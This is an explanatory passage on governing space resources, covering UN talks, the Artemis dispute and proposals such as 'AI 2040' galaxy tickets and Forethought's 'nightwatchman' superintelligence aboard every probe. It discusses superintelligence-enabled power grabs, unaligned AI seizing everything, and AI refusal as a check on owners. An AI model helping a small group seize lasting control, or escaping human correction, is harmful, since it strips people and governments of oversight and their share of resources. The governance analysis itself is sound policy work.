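Russia rejects the American interpretation. In a statement to the UN's space committee, *Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 14*, its delegation argued that space resources are legally inseparable from outer space. If so, the ban on appropriating space covers its minerals too. A Russian diplomat quoted by TASS warned of "serious risks" if countries rushed to agree on rules outside the committee.

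China has been less definite. In 2024 it asked the UN's working group on space resources to base its definition on the deep-space projects that countries are planning. One of the largest is the research station that China is developing with Russia near the lunar south pole. China has also brought back about 3.7 kilograms of lunar samples. It has neither signed the Accords nor passed its own space resource law. This leaves it free to oppose American mining or to follow the American example, depending on which country is ready to mine first.

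### The United Nations working group

Nine European countries proposed the working group in 2021 as an alternative to separate national rules. It belongs to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which wrote the main space treaties. Its mandate is to draft "initial recommended principles" for the committee to adopt by consensus (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). The General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution, but they would not be binding.

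Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, published a version that showed the disagreements in square brackets. Some passages mostly repeated the Outer Space Treaty. Others would have added new duties:

- Countries would give due regard to the interests of states that can't yet mine but may want to later.
- They would give priority to missions that serve science.
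- They would restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable, though a company could hardly put back ice that it had turned into fuel.

Members had not agreed on the central question of whether extracting resources counts as national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed clause that closely follows the Artemis Accords and would establish that extraction isn't inherently national appropriation. One delegation proposed considering a special international body to enforce the rules, and another proposed looking for ways to share the benefits equitably. The draft let countries revise the principles as mining developed but set no date for doing so.

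In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, reported that members wanted consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. In September he published a consolidated draft, with many of the earlier alternatives selected, combined or removed. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks the draft may become the foundation of international law on space resources. Members planned six meetings before the legal subcommittee's next session, in April 2027.

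The committee has more than 100 members, and any of them can block consensus. A deadlock keeps mining banned in Antarctica, but in space it leaves each government to act on its own interpretation of the treaty. The United States can therefore mine under its 2015 law even if the talks fail. As a result, countries without rockets have more reason to compromise than countries that have them.

### The first sales

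NASA tried to create a precedent in December 2020, when it agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies for a total of $25,001. One, Lunar Outpost, asked for only a dollar. The companies were to collect the soil and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon. None had done so by mid-2025. One had gone bankrupt, and failed landings had stopped the others.

The next sale could have some commercial value. In 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of lunar helium-3, a gas useful for cooling quantum computers, from the start-up Interlune by April 2029. Ice may be a more important test because many operators could want the same few deposits. China's Chang'e 7 mission and NASA's VIPER rover are designed to look for it near the Moon's south pole.

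Even a tiny sale could affect the law. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty has no rule that stops a country's activities from strengthening its legal position. Each sale that other governments accept without protest therefore makes it harder for them to argue later that extraction is illegal.

### Whether postponing was a mistake

Leaving ownership vague made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree during the Cold War. Neither knew which would reach the Moon first, and both gave up the chance to claim it. No country has claimed lunar territory since. More detailed rules might have kept one of them from joining, as they did in 1979, or set terms unsuited to the technology that later developed. Start-ups have raised money for lunar and asteroid mining without a treaty on ownership.

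Some of this evidence is weak. Lunar land has never been profitable, so the ban on claiming it is untested. Investment has also been small, and the Belfer Center (2025) warns that companies may miss out on further investment because the legal basis for owning resources is unclear.

The strongest objection is that vague rules favour whoever arrives first. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first countries to take the best sites for mining, science and bases, leaving later ones with places and activities that don't interfere with them. The duty to avoid interference protects existing operations, so it tends to favour early arrivals even if everyone obeys the treaty. A latecomer keeps its right of access to the Moon but may find that others have used or surrounded the best ice.

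Postponing the ownership rules was reasonable in 1967, when nobody knew enough to write mining rules. It is harder to defend now that companies are selling lunar materials in advance. Governments could at least limit the size and duration of safety zones before the first one covers a valuable deposit.

### Borrowing from the seabed or Antarctica

Several governments want a more complete system. Norway told the working group that the achievements of the International Seabed Authority could be "of particular relevance", and Austria also recommended considering the seabed regime. Belgium wants guarantees that all countries will share the profits. In *Exclusion or Sharing?*, O'Brien proposes keeping the Moon Agreement and adding a separate agreement on resources to carry out its Article 11.

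The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, whose members came from governments, companies and universities, proposed a lighter version in 2019. An operator would register a priority right to search for or extract resources in a limited area for a limited time. Countries would share benefits such as training and access to data, but payments would not be compulsory. Luxembourg and the Netherlands' *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024) put the Hague group's ideas before the UN working group. A registry of temporary rights would deal with the main weakness of safety zones, and the space powers would find it easier to accept than an agency that collects royalties. It would give poorer countries less than the seabed treaty promises, though they have yet to receive any mining revenue under that treaty.

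Barentine and Venkatesan use Antarctica as their model instead. They want the law to recognise space as an environment and make its protection a condition of approval for new projects. This could protect scientifically valuable craters, and it would be easiest to agree on before anyone has invested in mining them. But a complete ban on mining would be harder to maintain on the Moon than in Antarctica, because lunar crews may need local ice for water, oxygen and fuel, while Antarctic stations can bring in their supplies by ship.

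## Why AI could make unowned resources valuable soon

The parties to the Moon Agreement agreed to wait until lunar mining was about to become feasible before writing rules for it. If AI speeds up research enough, that moment could arrive while governments still think it is decades away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

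They illustrate the pace by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. On the same scale, the eleven years between the 1958 shelf convention and the discovery of the Ekofisk oil field would shrink to about thirteen months. Negotiations would not speed up to match, because people would still have to read the drafts, consult their governments and vote.

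### From faster research to faster industry

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. This growth matters for science only if each copy can do a researcher's job.

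MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will be able to do almost all the thinking in research within two decades. Much of their evidence comes from tests with clear right answers, and they accept that real research is messier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

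In the cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total, or about ten million times in all. Progress would grow by much less, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade needs roughly 1,000 times as much effort. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected growth is still a thousand times larger. That extra factor of ten is a guess, though, and if a laboratory has to wait two years for a result, more thinking may not shorten the wait.

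Finally, the new technology has to change physical industry. If robots could replace nearly all skilled manual workers, they could build factories that make more robots, and output might double every few years or even every few months. The main obstacles are the cost of robots and the difficulty of controlling them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the cost to fall with mass production, as it did for solar panels, which have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976. But solar panels have no moving parts, so robot prices may not fall in the same way.

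Even if every step holds, not all feasibility dates will move equally. A century of progress on average could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation, whereas a lunar mine needs better rockets, robots and refining equipment. Suppose a mine is 50 years away, of which 40 are design work and 10 are test flights and construction that nobody can hurry. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the mine is

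40 / 10 + 10 = 14 years

away. Progress towards the mine is then only about 3.6 times faster, but governments would still have little time to spare. The seabed rules took twelve years to negotiate.

### What AI does now

Current uses of AI in space are much more modest. In 2025 Stanford researchers used machine learning to help robots aboard the International Space Station plan their movements 50% to 60% faster, according to Brookings. CEPA's *AI space race regulations required* describes an industry that promises to use AI to track and manoeuvre thousands of satellites and to build robots for exploring the Moon. On land, mining companies such as KoBold Metals use machine learning to help decide where to drill. Better prospecting might locate a good deposit on the Moon or the seabed, but it would not make the deposit cheaper to reach.

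A factory that can copy itself from lunar rock would need to mine, refine, manufacture and repair without anyone nearby to help, and robots are still far from doing that. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

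### The resources at stake

Orbits around Earth are the nearest of these resources. Companies could use them to collect solar power or, as SpaceX plans, to run data centres. Matching the world's present energy use would take about 64,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Lithuania, if they were in constant sunlight and turned 20% of it into electricity. Building them would be an enormous project, but they would take up only a tiny part of the space around Earth.

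The Moon and the asteroids could supply building material. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some materials scarce on Earth are far more abundant there. A company could use the metals to build more equipment in space, so they could be valuable even if they weren't worth shipping to Earth.

The high seas could also become valuable as a site for solar farms. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that solar farms on less than 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times as much. That would require panels that capture nearly all the energy in the sunlight. At 20% efficiency, the farms would cover about 7% of the oceans, an area about the size of North America. No country can claim sovereignty over the high seas, but a floating solar farm would keep other users out of the water it covered, much as a mining operation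 could on the Moon.

The largest and most distant resource is other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies that spacecraft could eventually reach, each with around 100 billion stars. They calculate that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. The physics supports this, since each probe needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules and the Sun emits enough for all of them in about 14 seconds. But this is the minimum launch energy, and it excludes energy losses, slowing down at the destination, and building the equipment to collect the Sun's power.

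### How much sunlight misses the Earth

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth blocks only a small disc of that light. If the Earth's radius is *R* and its distance from the Sun is *d*, the disc has an area of π*R*², while the sunlight at that distance is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two-billionths, which is about four times too high and makes their case look slightly weaker than it is. *How to make the future better* says energy could increase a billionfold.

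Nobody could use most of that energy on Earth. Fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the planet would warm it by tens of degrees, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. The billionfold figure therefore matters only if factories and computers in space become valuable in their own right. It is also an upper limit, which a country could approach only by surrounding the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere).

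### How a short lead could become permanent

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* warns that whoever first builds self-replicating industry beyond the Earth might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Suppose two countries build such industries, one of them *L* years after the other, and each industry doubles in size every *T* years. The leader's industry is then

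2^(*L*/*T*)

times as large as its rival's. With a one-year lead and a doubling time of 20 years, it is only 4% larger. If the doubling time is six months, it is four times as large, so the leader would hold 80% of the good sites when they ran out. If it is one month, the leader's industry is about 4,000 times as large.

Countries have turned temporary advantages into lasting ones before. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Russia had to fight for much of that land, but nobody lives on the asteroids, so a country could take them without attacking anyone or making other countries poorer than before.

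It might not clearly break the law either, because governments disagree about whether the Outer Space Treaty lets anyone own what they extract. If the leader's industry doubled every six months and a dispute took five years to settle, the industry would double ten times in those years, growing about a thousandfold.

Readers discussing *3 stages of competition for the long term future* object that growth on Earth might give a country overwhelming power before it needs anything from space. They also object that radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets could prevent a single country from dominating permanently. Rivals could also respond before the leader pulled far ahead, since its launch sites, chip factories and government would still be on Earth.

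### Bargaining while the winner is unknown

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that if one of them wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. As in the earlier example of two risk-averse countries, the leading country would demand more as its lead grew, and would have no reason to make a deal once it had won.

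The enormous wealth at stake could make sharing easier. If an economy grows a thousandfold, people in a country with 80% of it would live almost as well as if their country had all of it. But governments also care about their power relative to rivals, so they would still value the last 20% highly if it might allow a rival to defend itself.

A winner would also have to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help. Each country might, for example, build automated armed forces and let the other verify that they would obey the treaty. That would remove the main weakness of an early bargain, but the technology might not be ready until one side was already well ahead.

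An agreement between the two leading countries might not help anyone else. They could divide the solar system between themselves and leave out the countries that had no chance of winning, as the North Sea states left out Switzerland and Austria.

### Would early rules bind a superintelligent power?

A country that controlled superintelligence might ignore the rules or rewrite them. Advanced AI could make that country's outside option, *V* − *C* − *B*, more attractive. It could raise the value of the resource, *V*, because self-replicating industry would have more uses for the material, and lower the cost of extraction, *C*, by replacing expensive human work. It could also reduce the penalty for breaking the rule, *B*, if other countries became too weak to impose sanctions or go to war.

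MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that early agreements can set lasting precedents. They note that the last major treaty on space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also expect important new agreements by about 2027. The treaty's age is weak evidence that early agreements last, because its ban on appropriation is untested.

Their argument about timing is better. A rule could be useful if it stopped a country from becoming all-powerful, even if it couldn't restrain one that already was. If grabbing resources in space were clearly illegal, other governments would be more likely to intervene while they still could. At that stage, the leading country would also still depend on foreign suppliers, investors and its own courts, so *B* would be larger than it would be later.

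AI systems might also restrain their owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to state in model specifications, which describe how an AI should behave, that it should refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power. If AI systems did most of the work of designing and running a space industry, their refusal could matter more than protests from other countries. This protection would last only until someone in control of the AI could retrain it.

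### How soon it could matter

Forethought is working on space governance, but it is much less confident that this work is important now than it is about the other projects it recommends. This is because space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI progress), when far more capable AI could help governments write better rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that treaties and institutions take years to set up, and that some bargains will no longer be possible once the winner is known.

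Few people have studied the physical obstacles. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult it would be to build a Dyson sphere or an interstellar probe, even with a vast AI workforce. It found only one public analysis of the kind it calls for, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and estimated that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. Engineers can sometimes show that a technology is possible long before it exists, but that doesn't establish when it will make a profit. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before they were used.

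Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Space companies also have to wait for licences, insurance and safety tests. But these delays depend partly on governments, and a government that feared losing a race could remove many of them, as the United States has begun to do for seabed mining.

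Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. According to Patel, in November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes a world in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence by ten years when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

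These dates are for AI, and resources in space could take much longer to become profitable. Suppose that the lunar mine in the earlier example would open in 2076 without help from AI, and that its design work comes first. If that work became ten times faster in 2028, the mine would open in about 2042. If the speedup came in 2040, it would open in about 2053. Arvid Pardo's mistaken forecast for seabed mining is a reason to treat even the later date with caution.

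## Proposals for dividing the resources AI could open up

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed plan for dividing these resources in advance. In its *AI 2040* scenario, delaying superintelligence gives people about a decade to decide who will own the rest of the universe. The group set out the plan's terms in July 2026, in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Critics want to change those terms. The research group Forethought has looked for ways to stop anyone from taking the resources before people agree on how to divide them.

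| Proposal | Who receives what | When | Can they sell it? | Who enforces it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* | Everyone gets a claim | Possibly in stages | Yes, perhaps after a wait | AI guards on probes | Lotteries for phone licences |
| Inalienable shares | Everyone gets a claim | At the start | No | Not specified | National allotments of orbits |
| Later rounds | Winners of future competitions or civic processes | As more distant regions open | Open | Not specified | Coffee quotas that members reset |
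| Approval above a threshold | Nobody, without approval | Once industry in space reaches a set size | Open | Governments | The Moon Agreement's trigger |
| Ban on interstellar travel | Nobody | Until governments lift it | No | Governments | Antarctic mining ban |
| Temporary agreement | The members, on interim terms | Until they agree on new terms | Open | The members | Intelsat |

### A ticket for every person

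Readers discussing *AI 2040 Plan A* call the claims "tickets". One reader estimates that each ticket would be worth a ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach. That is about one galaxy per person, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count.

Few people could use a galaxy themselves, so under the plan many would probably sell their claims, as a group of dentists did when they won a phone licence in a lottery and sold it to a phone company. One advantage over the reserved orbits and mine sites is that the claims belong to people, so the money from a sale would not have to pass through a government, as the money in Tonga did.

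The plan is also meant to prevent a struggle for bargaining power. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine their share, they will spend the intelligence explosion trying to get ahead of each other instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

The critique describes several other terms:

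- **Tranches.** One option is to distribute 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.
- **A waiting period.** People might have to wait before selling their claims. The supplement concedes that this is somewhat paternalistic.
- **A reward for good conduct.** In the epilogue, 10% of the resources go to people who behaved altruistically.

If each tranche came ten times later than the one before, the tenth and last would come in 10 billion years. Later generations could then correct mistakes in the earlier tranches. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the first tranche alone would contain about a billion galaxies, so a mistake in it would still be enormous.

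A waiting period would help most if people learned what their claims were worth in the meantime. People who know about the reward for altruism can behave well to win it, though the critic expects most of them to concentrate on accumulating wealth instead.

Owners would also have to obey some universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture. According to the supplement, superintelligent AI might need to do "non-trivial reflection" to work out what those bans cover. A reader asked why people wouldn't then use the same AI to work out what an ideal civilisation looks like before dividing anything. One of the plan's authors replied that handing most of these questions to AI is basically the right approach, but it may be very difficult to build AI with good enough philosophical judgement.

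### Would a few people buy everything?

The critic mainly objects that people could trade their claims for property on Earth, so whoever was rich when advanced AI arrived could buy most of the universe and keep it permanently. The critic compares this to the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the early 1990s to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

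The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse in which prices rose more than twentyfold in 1992. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s and a "Citizen's Dividend" raises the average person's wealth by about as much, so few people would have to sell their rights to a galaxy to buy food. Second, a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped the rigged auctions of 1995, in which banks lent money to the government and some of Russia's most valuable oil and metals companies changed hands.

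Galaxies may be cheap if everybody owns one, although one reader of the plan doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. If 4 billion people would each accept $1,000, buyers would need $4 trillion, which is less than 1% of the world's household wealth today. The outcome therefore depends on how low a price people would accept, which most have never had a reason to consider.

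The critic argues that unequal shares could affect how long people live, as well as how much luxury they enjoy. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy may ultimately determine how long a mind can keep running. If so, a person with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand. The critic accepts that even the poorer person would live for an extremely long time, so the complaint is mainly about fairness. Another reader thinks the inequality would grow, because the rich would use their property to change the laws and take more.

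The critic's first remedy is to make each share inalienable, so that its owner couldn't sell it, lease it for a thousand years or borrow against it. Americans already can't sell their future Social Security benefits. But someone who cares only about life on Earth then couldn't exchange a distant galaxy for something useful. The critic suggests that such a person could mine the galaxy and send the output home, but for most galaxies the first delivery would take many millions of years.

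A ban on sales would also be hard to enforce. An owner could keep the title to a galaxy but sign over nearly all of its output to a company. Nauru's arrangement with The Metals Company is similar, in that a developing country still formally controls the reserved site. An inalienable share would need a rule on who may manage the resource and how much of the profit the manager may keep.

Redistribution through taxes would avoid these problems. The critic expects it to remain politically unacceptable, but another reader points out that people often defend inequality as a reward for work and talent, or because they hope to become rich themselves. Those reasons would be much weaker if AI did all the work.

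### Later rounds and the cloning problem

The critic's second remedy is to leave most of the universe unallocated. People would first divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth. Later, they would assign the region between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years away through a competition or civic process, and each region farther out would have its own round.

The first round would be much smaller than *AI 2040*'s first tranche. The space within 1,000 light-years contains roughly 10 million stars, so about 800 people would share each one. A small first round would leave plenty for people who missed it. But owners in the first region would have a head start in reaching the second, since they could launch probes from the edge of the first. Later rounds would be fair only if those owners had to wait for each round's result.

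A reader objected that if every person gets an equal share in each round and AI makes it possible to create digital copies of people, someone could cheat by copying themselves. If one of 10 billion people made 10 billion copies before the second round, that person and the copies would receive about half of the resources distributed in that round. People could do the same more slowly by having many children and raising them to share their aims.

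The critic accepts that this could ruin the plan and suggests counting all copies of a person as one claimant. That would work for exact copies, but it would be much harder to apply to copies that had lived separate lives for a century and might reasonably object to sharing one vote. The International Telecommunication Union has an easier version of this problem, because new countries are rare and need recognition from other governments.

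Fixing the list of claimants on a single date would prevent cheating, but it would also exclude everyone born afterwards. Forethought's researchers have discussed a compromise in which everyone alive receives an equal share and some resources are kept for future generations. Somebody would have to manage that reserve for people who aren't yet alive to object if it is mismanaged. The International Seabed Authority's Enterprise was supposed to manage a similar reserve for developing countries, but it has never mined anything.

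### Whether property rights would survive

*On owning galaxies* rejects the assumption behind all these schemes that property rights will still be enforced. It attributes the idea that OpenAI shares will soon buy moons and galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination". Property depends on the courts, police and armies that protect it. If a superintelligent AI becomes more powerful than all of them, owners will keep their property only if the AI, or whoever controls it, wants them to.

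A comment on *On owning galaxies* distinguishes three possibilities. If developers fail to align AI with human aims, nobody gets anything. If they build an AI that does whatever is morally best, it might redistribute all wealth, but alignment researchers aren't currently trying to build one. If AI instead follows its developer's written specification, much as it does now, existing property rights could survive, and it would be worth having a plan for them.

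The comment is right that a plan can be useful without working in every case. But the third possibility is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company or government that writes the specification could keep a galaxy for itself. A ticket to that galaxy would depend on its goodwill.

### Rules for before anyone decides

Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* discusses the solar system separately from the stars. A temporary lead in the solar system could become permanent, and the stars hold almost all the resources anyone will ever be able to use.

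For the solar system, Forethought suggests building an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty forbids "seizers keepers", the principle that whoever grabs a resource owns it. This wouldn't need a new treaty, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Dinner (2026) reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* that the president had asserted a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law.

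Forethought's researchers have also considered banning the use of resources in space, or requiring approval for it, only above a certain threshold. A small lunar mine could go ahead, but an industry big enough to dominate the world would be banned or need approval. Like the Moon Agreement, this would postpone the hard decision until it mattered, but governments could measure whether the threshold had been reached instead of arguing about whether exploitation had become feasible.

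The threshold would have to be very low. Suppose the rule applied once a country's space industry used 1% as much energy as the whole world uses today. If that industry doubled every six months, it would match the world's current energy use about three years and four months later. A threshold of 0.01% would allow about six and a half years, little more than half the time governments needed to write the seabed rules.

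Who gives approval matters just as much. If every country had to agree, a deadlock would keep the ban in place, as in Antarctica. That protects weak countries but gives the strongest one a reason to leave. If a majority of countries could approve a project, its backers could buy votes with promises of revenue.

*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes that humanity never use more than one-eighth of the solar system's resources. The limit is meant to leave time to adjust before exponential growth uses up the rest. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, so it would go from using an eighth of the resources to using all of them in three doublings, or about 60 years. If it doubled every six months, that would take only 18 months.

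The simplest option for the stars is a moratorium on interstellar travel. Unlike a ban on asteroid mining, it would leave countries with plenty of resources to use in the meantime. Waiting would also sacrifice very little. Some galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year, so a thousand-year delay would forfeit about one part in five million.

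An agreement to divide resources in space would be hard to enforce because one violation could be impossible to undo. A government can close an illegal mine but may be unable to catch a probe. If a probe left at 99% of the speed of light and a second probe followed ten years later at 99.9%, the second would take 1,100 years to catch up. By then the first could have stopped at another star and built many more probes. Governments would have to detect every launch, or at least every machine capable of one.

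### Intelsat's temporary terms

Forethought also suggests agreements that are explicitly temporary. Its example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments created it under "interim agreements" in 1964, when the United States was far ahead in the technology. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, held about 61% of the investment and votes and managed the network. Its share could not fall below half, however many countries joined.

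Talks on permanent terms opened five years later, as the members had agreed, and the new agreements came into force in 1973. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade other countries to join.

The permanent agreements based each member's share on how much it used the satellites. A country that accounted for 10% of the use supplied 10% of the capital and received 10% of the returns. If its use fell to 8%, its share fell too, and other members bought the difference. Comsat's share dropped below a quarter by the 1990s without members having to negotiate each change. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board.

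Unusually for a leading country, the United States accepted a smaller share in an organisation it could have dominated. But it needed the other members. An international phone call requires equipment at both ends, so a satellite network is worth little to its owner if no other country will connect to it. A self-replicating factory on the Moon would not need foreign partners in this way.

Shares based on use would also work differently for raw materials. Many countries that couldn't build a satellite could still make phone calls through Intelsat. If governments divided asteroids according to who was using them, the country with the most advanced robots would get nearly all of them.

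In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch two Franco-German satellites, called Symphonie, only if their owners didn't use them to compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses whether the United States could use a larger launch advantage to "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space. SpaceX's Starship could give it about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by attacking launch sites. Parrack and Davidson think American dominance in space could affect a bargain between the United States and China even without a space race.

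A temporary agreement on space resources would also need a rule for what happens if the next talks fail. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them, so the United States kept its majority throughout the negotiations. The leading country could stall if an agreement on asteroids expired, but it would have a reason to bargain if further expansion were banned until countries reached a new agreement.

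### A guard on every probe

None of these agreements would be easy to enforce between stars. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought cites evidence that historical empires could hold together when messages took up to about three months to arrive.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement, which is to send the enforcer along with the settlers. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The plan works as follows:

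1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman.
2. When the probe starts a colony, the nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone in it. It may have to monitor factories and any new AI systems.
3. The nightwatchman prevents a short list of acts, such as seizing other people's resources. It otherwise leaves the colony to govern itself.
4. No further probe can leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board.
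5. Authorities that people accept as legitimate can send changes to the rules, for example after a universal vote.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes. Its role resembles that of a sponsoring state in seabed mining, but unlike Nauru's regulators, it would be on site and could stop violations.

Assigning property is only part of the reason for having rules on settling space. Without them, settlers might burn up entire stars to send their probes slightly faster than their rivals', an extreme case of the race that economists expect under first possession. A colony could also create suffering on an enormous scale. It might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance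 that vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately.

If people settled a million billion star systems and the nightwatchman in each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing, about a thousand would fail. Forethought therefore wants nightwatchmen reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, is far below one. It accepts that nobody can build such a system today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible.

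Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal. One is that bad rules could become permanent, because some colonies would eventually be too far away to receive updates. Making the rules easy to change would reduce that risk, but would also make them easier to corrupt.

Another objection is that a single bug could affect every colony at once. Using several different designs would protect against this, but it would also raise the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, the chance that every colony is unprotected is 1%. With ten, the chance that all the designs fail is almost zero, but the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Several designs are therefore better against dangers that stay local, such as theft, while a single design is better against vacuum decay, because one failure is enough to destroy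 everyone.

The nightwatchman would also reduce people's freedom and privacy, even if it watched only large industrial sites. Forethought suggests that it could switch itself off once the universe's expansion had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other, though this would leave nobody to prevent suffering in them. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its short list of rules.

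That condition makes it hard to use the proposal to settle ownership early. Its supporters would need a way to verify a superintelligent AI's behaviour before the first capable probe left, and all the leading countries would have to trust the result. A country that wrote the nightwatchman's rules alone would gain more power than any government has ever had.

### Settling the question now or keeping it open

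*Carving up the future* compares the division of space to the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. Spain and Portugal signed it within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage to the Americas in March 1493. They drew a line through the Atlantic, with Spain taking the non-Christian lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. They had no maps of the new lands, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia.

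The treaty worked for a while between its two parties. Portugal obtained Brazil, which its sailors reached in 1500. But the negotiators had drawn only one line, which left the other side of the globe undivided. Portuguese ships sailing east and Spanish ships sailing west reached the same spice islands in what is now Indonesia, and both countries claimed them. Haddock thought few people in 1400 would have foreseen this conflict. Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats in 1529 to settle the dispute. Portuguese settlers later moved far past the line in South America, and the two countries abandoned the line in 1750.

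Countries outside the treaty had even less reason to respect it. France, England and the Netherlands founded colonies on land the treaty had given to Spain or Portugal. The people who already lived in the Americas had no part in the negotiations.

A deal between the United States and China to divide the solar system would have some of the same defects as the Treaty of Tordesillas. The countries which that treaty excluded were able to catch up, but this might be impossible once the two leaders had self-replicating industries in space.

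Those who want to settle the question early reply that waiting can also make a result permanent. If one country takes the asteroids before there is any agreement, it decides the question for everybody. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* argues that limits may be far easier to adopt before anyone has an interest in opposing them.

Much of this disagreement disappears if governments decide limits and ownership separately. They could agree early that nobody may launch an interstellar probe or expand quickly in space without permission, and settle the final shares later. They wouldn't have to assign ownership of galaxies while knowing no more about them than Spain and Portugal knew about the lands they divided in 1494. They would still have to enforce the limits against whichever country was ahead.
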